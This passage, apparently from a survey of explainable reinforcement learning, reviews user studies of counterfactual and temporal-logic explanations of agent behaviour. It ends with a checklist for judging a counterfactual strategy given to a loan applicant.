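In the RACCER user study, participants first saw ten states with the agent's action and its counterfactuals, then predicted the action in ten new states without help. Their accuracy differed by five percentage points between the two kinds of counterfactual, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0185). But no participants saw the first ten actions without counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much either kind helped.

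The participants also had to choose between an agent that avoids costly actions and one that finishes quickly. Neither group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful for understanding the agent, but the explanations did not help them pick the right agent.

**Robot plans.** The large difference is mostly due to missing information. Half of the plans failed for several reasons, and the older method gave only the first. People using the older method did worse than random yes-or-no guessing, which would get two of four right on average. They could also answer "not sure", which counted as wrong. The study therefore supports giving all the reasons for a failure but provides little evidence about how to word them. Boggess and colleagues later studied agents with separate policies and report two further studies that found significantly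 better answers and higher ratings for understanding and satisfaction.

Four of the eight participants who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, compared with one of five in the other group. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in favour of ASQ-IT about three times in ten. The ASQ-IT group did test its ideas more actively, with six of eight participants revising their first hypothesis, compared with one of five in the other group.

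In a separate study, Amitai and colleagues asked 40 people without training in logic to match queries with clips or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent chose the correct answer from four options. In most errors, participants either confused "behind" with "in front of" or overlooked conditions on what happens between the start and end of a clip. The second error matters for explanations based on temporal logic, because such a condition may be what the explanation is meant to convey.

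A control group that gets no explanation would show whether an explanation helps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses this design in a randomised trial with 70 people. It measures their satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately from how well they find the causes of an agent's failure.

### Ranges and preferences

Two studies of how to explain single decisions, rather than policies, are relevant to presenting a counterfactual strategy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups, who received no explanation, feature-importance scores, counterfactuals with exact values, or counterfactuals with ranges. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. This result favours "at most 14 times in 100" over "14 times in 100", provided that every value in the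 range meets the limit.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested whether people prefer the smallest change. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, participants preferred the explanation with the smallest change in only 63.81 per cent of cases. After a two-day study in which 41 people dealt with realistic credit applications, the researchers built a model of personal preferences that predicted people's choices with 84.37 per cent accuracy. An analyst who does not know a client's preferences can offer several valid strategies. However, people may not follow the advice they say they prefer.

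None of these studies tested whether people achieve their goal more often after receiving a counterfactual strategy. In the loan example, a bank could test this by giving the explanation to a random half of its impatient clients and comparing how many in each half resubmit and how many get the loan. Gajcin and colleagues note that researchers had applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

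### A checklist for a delivered explanation

Suppose the loan client receives this advice: "If you quit at most 14 times in 100 when the bank asks for rework, your probability of rejection will be at most 0.2."

| | What to check | Result for this advice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the explanation change what the person asked about: a state, a run, a policy, a rule or the task? | It concerns future habits. It does not show whether last Tuesday's application could have succeeded. |
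| Model | Who controls the changed actions, and where do the probabilities come from? | The client controls quitting. The probabilities are made up for the example. |
| Distance | What counts as a small change, and would another measure give different advice? | It combines the number of changed states with the average and largest change. The largest change alone would lead to three new habits. |
| Guarantee | Which claims has someone proved, and which are estimates? | On the model, the probability of rejection is provably at most 0.198. |
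| Solver status | Did the search finish, run out of time or prove that no solution exists? | The exact optimum is 14.47 times in 100. Rounding down keeps the advice valid. |
| Sensitivity | Does the advice still work if the probabilities are slightly wrong? | No. If the bank sends back 55 per cent of direct applications instead of 50, the probability of rejection is 0.213. |
| Readability | Can the person repeat the advice correctly and follow it? | Someone who applies only once cannot quit 14 times in 100. "Always resubmit" is clearer, and it lowers the probability of rejection to 0.145. |
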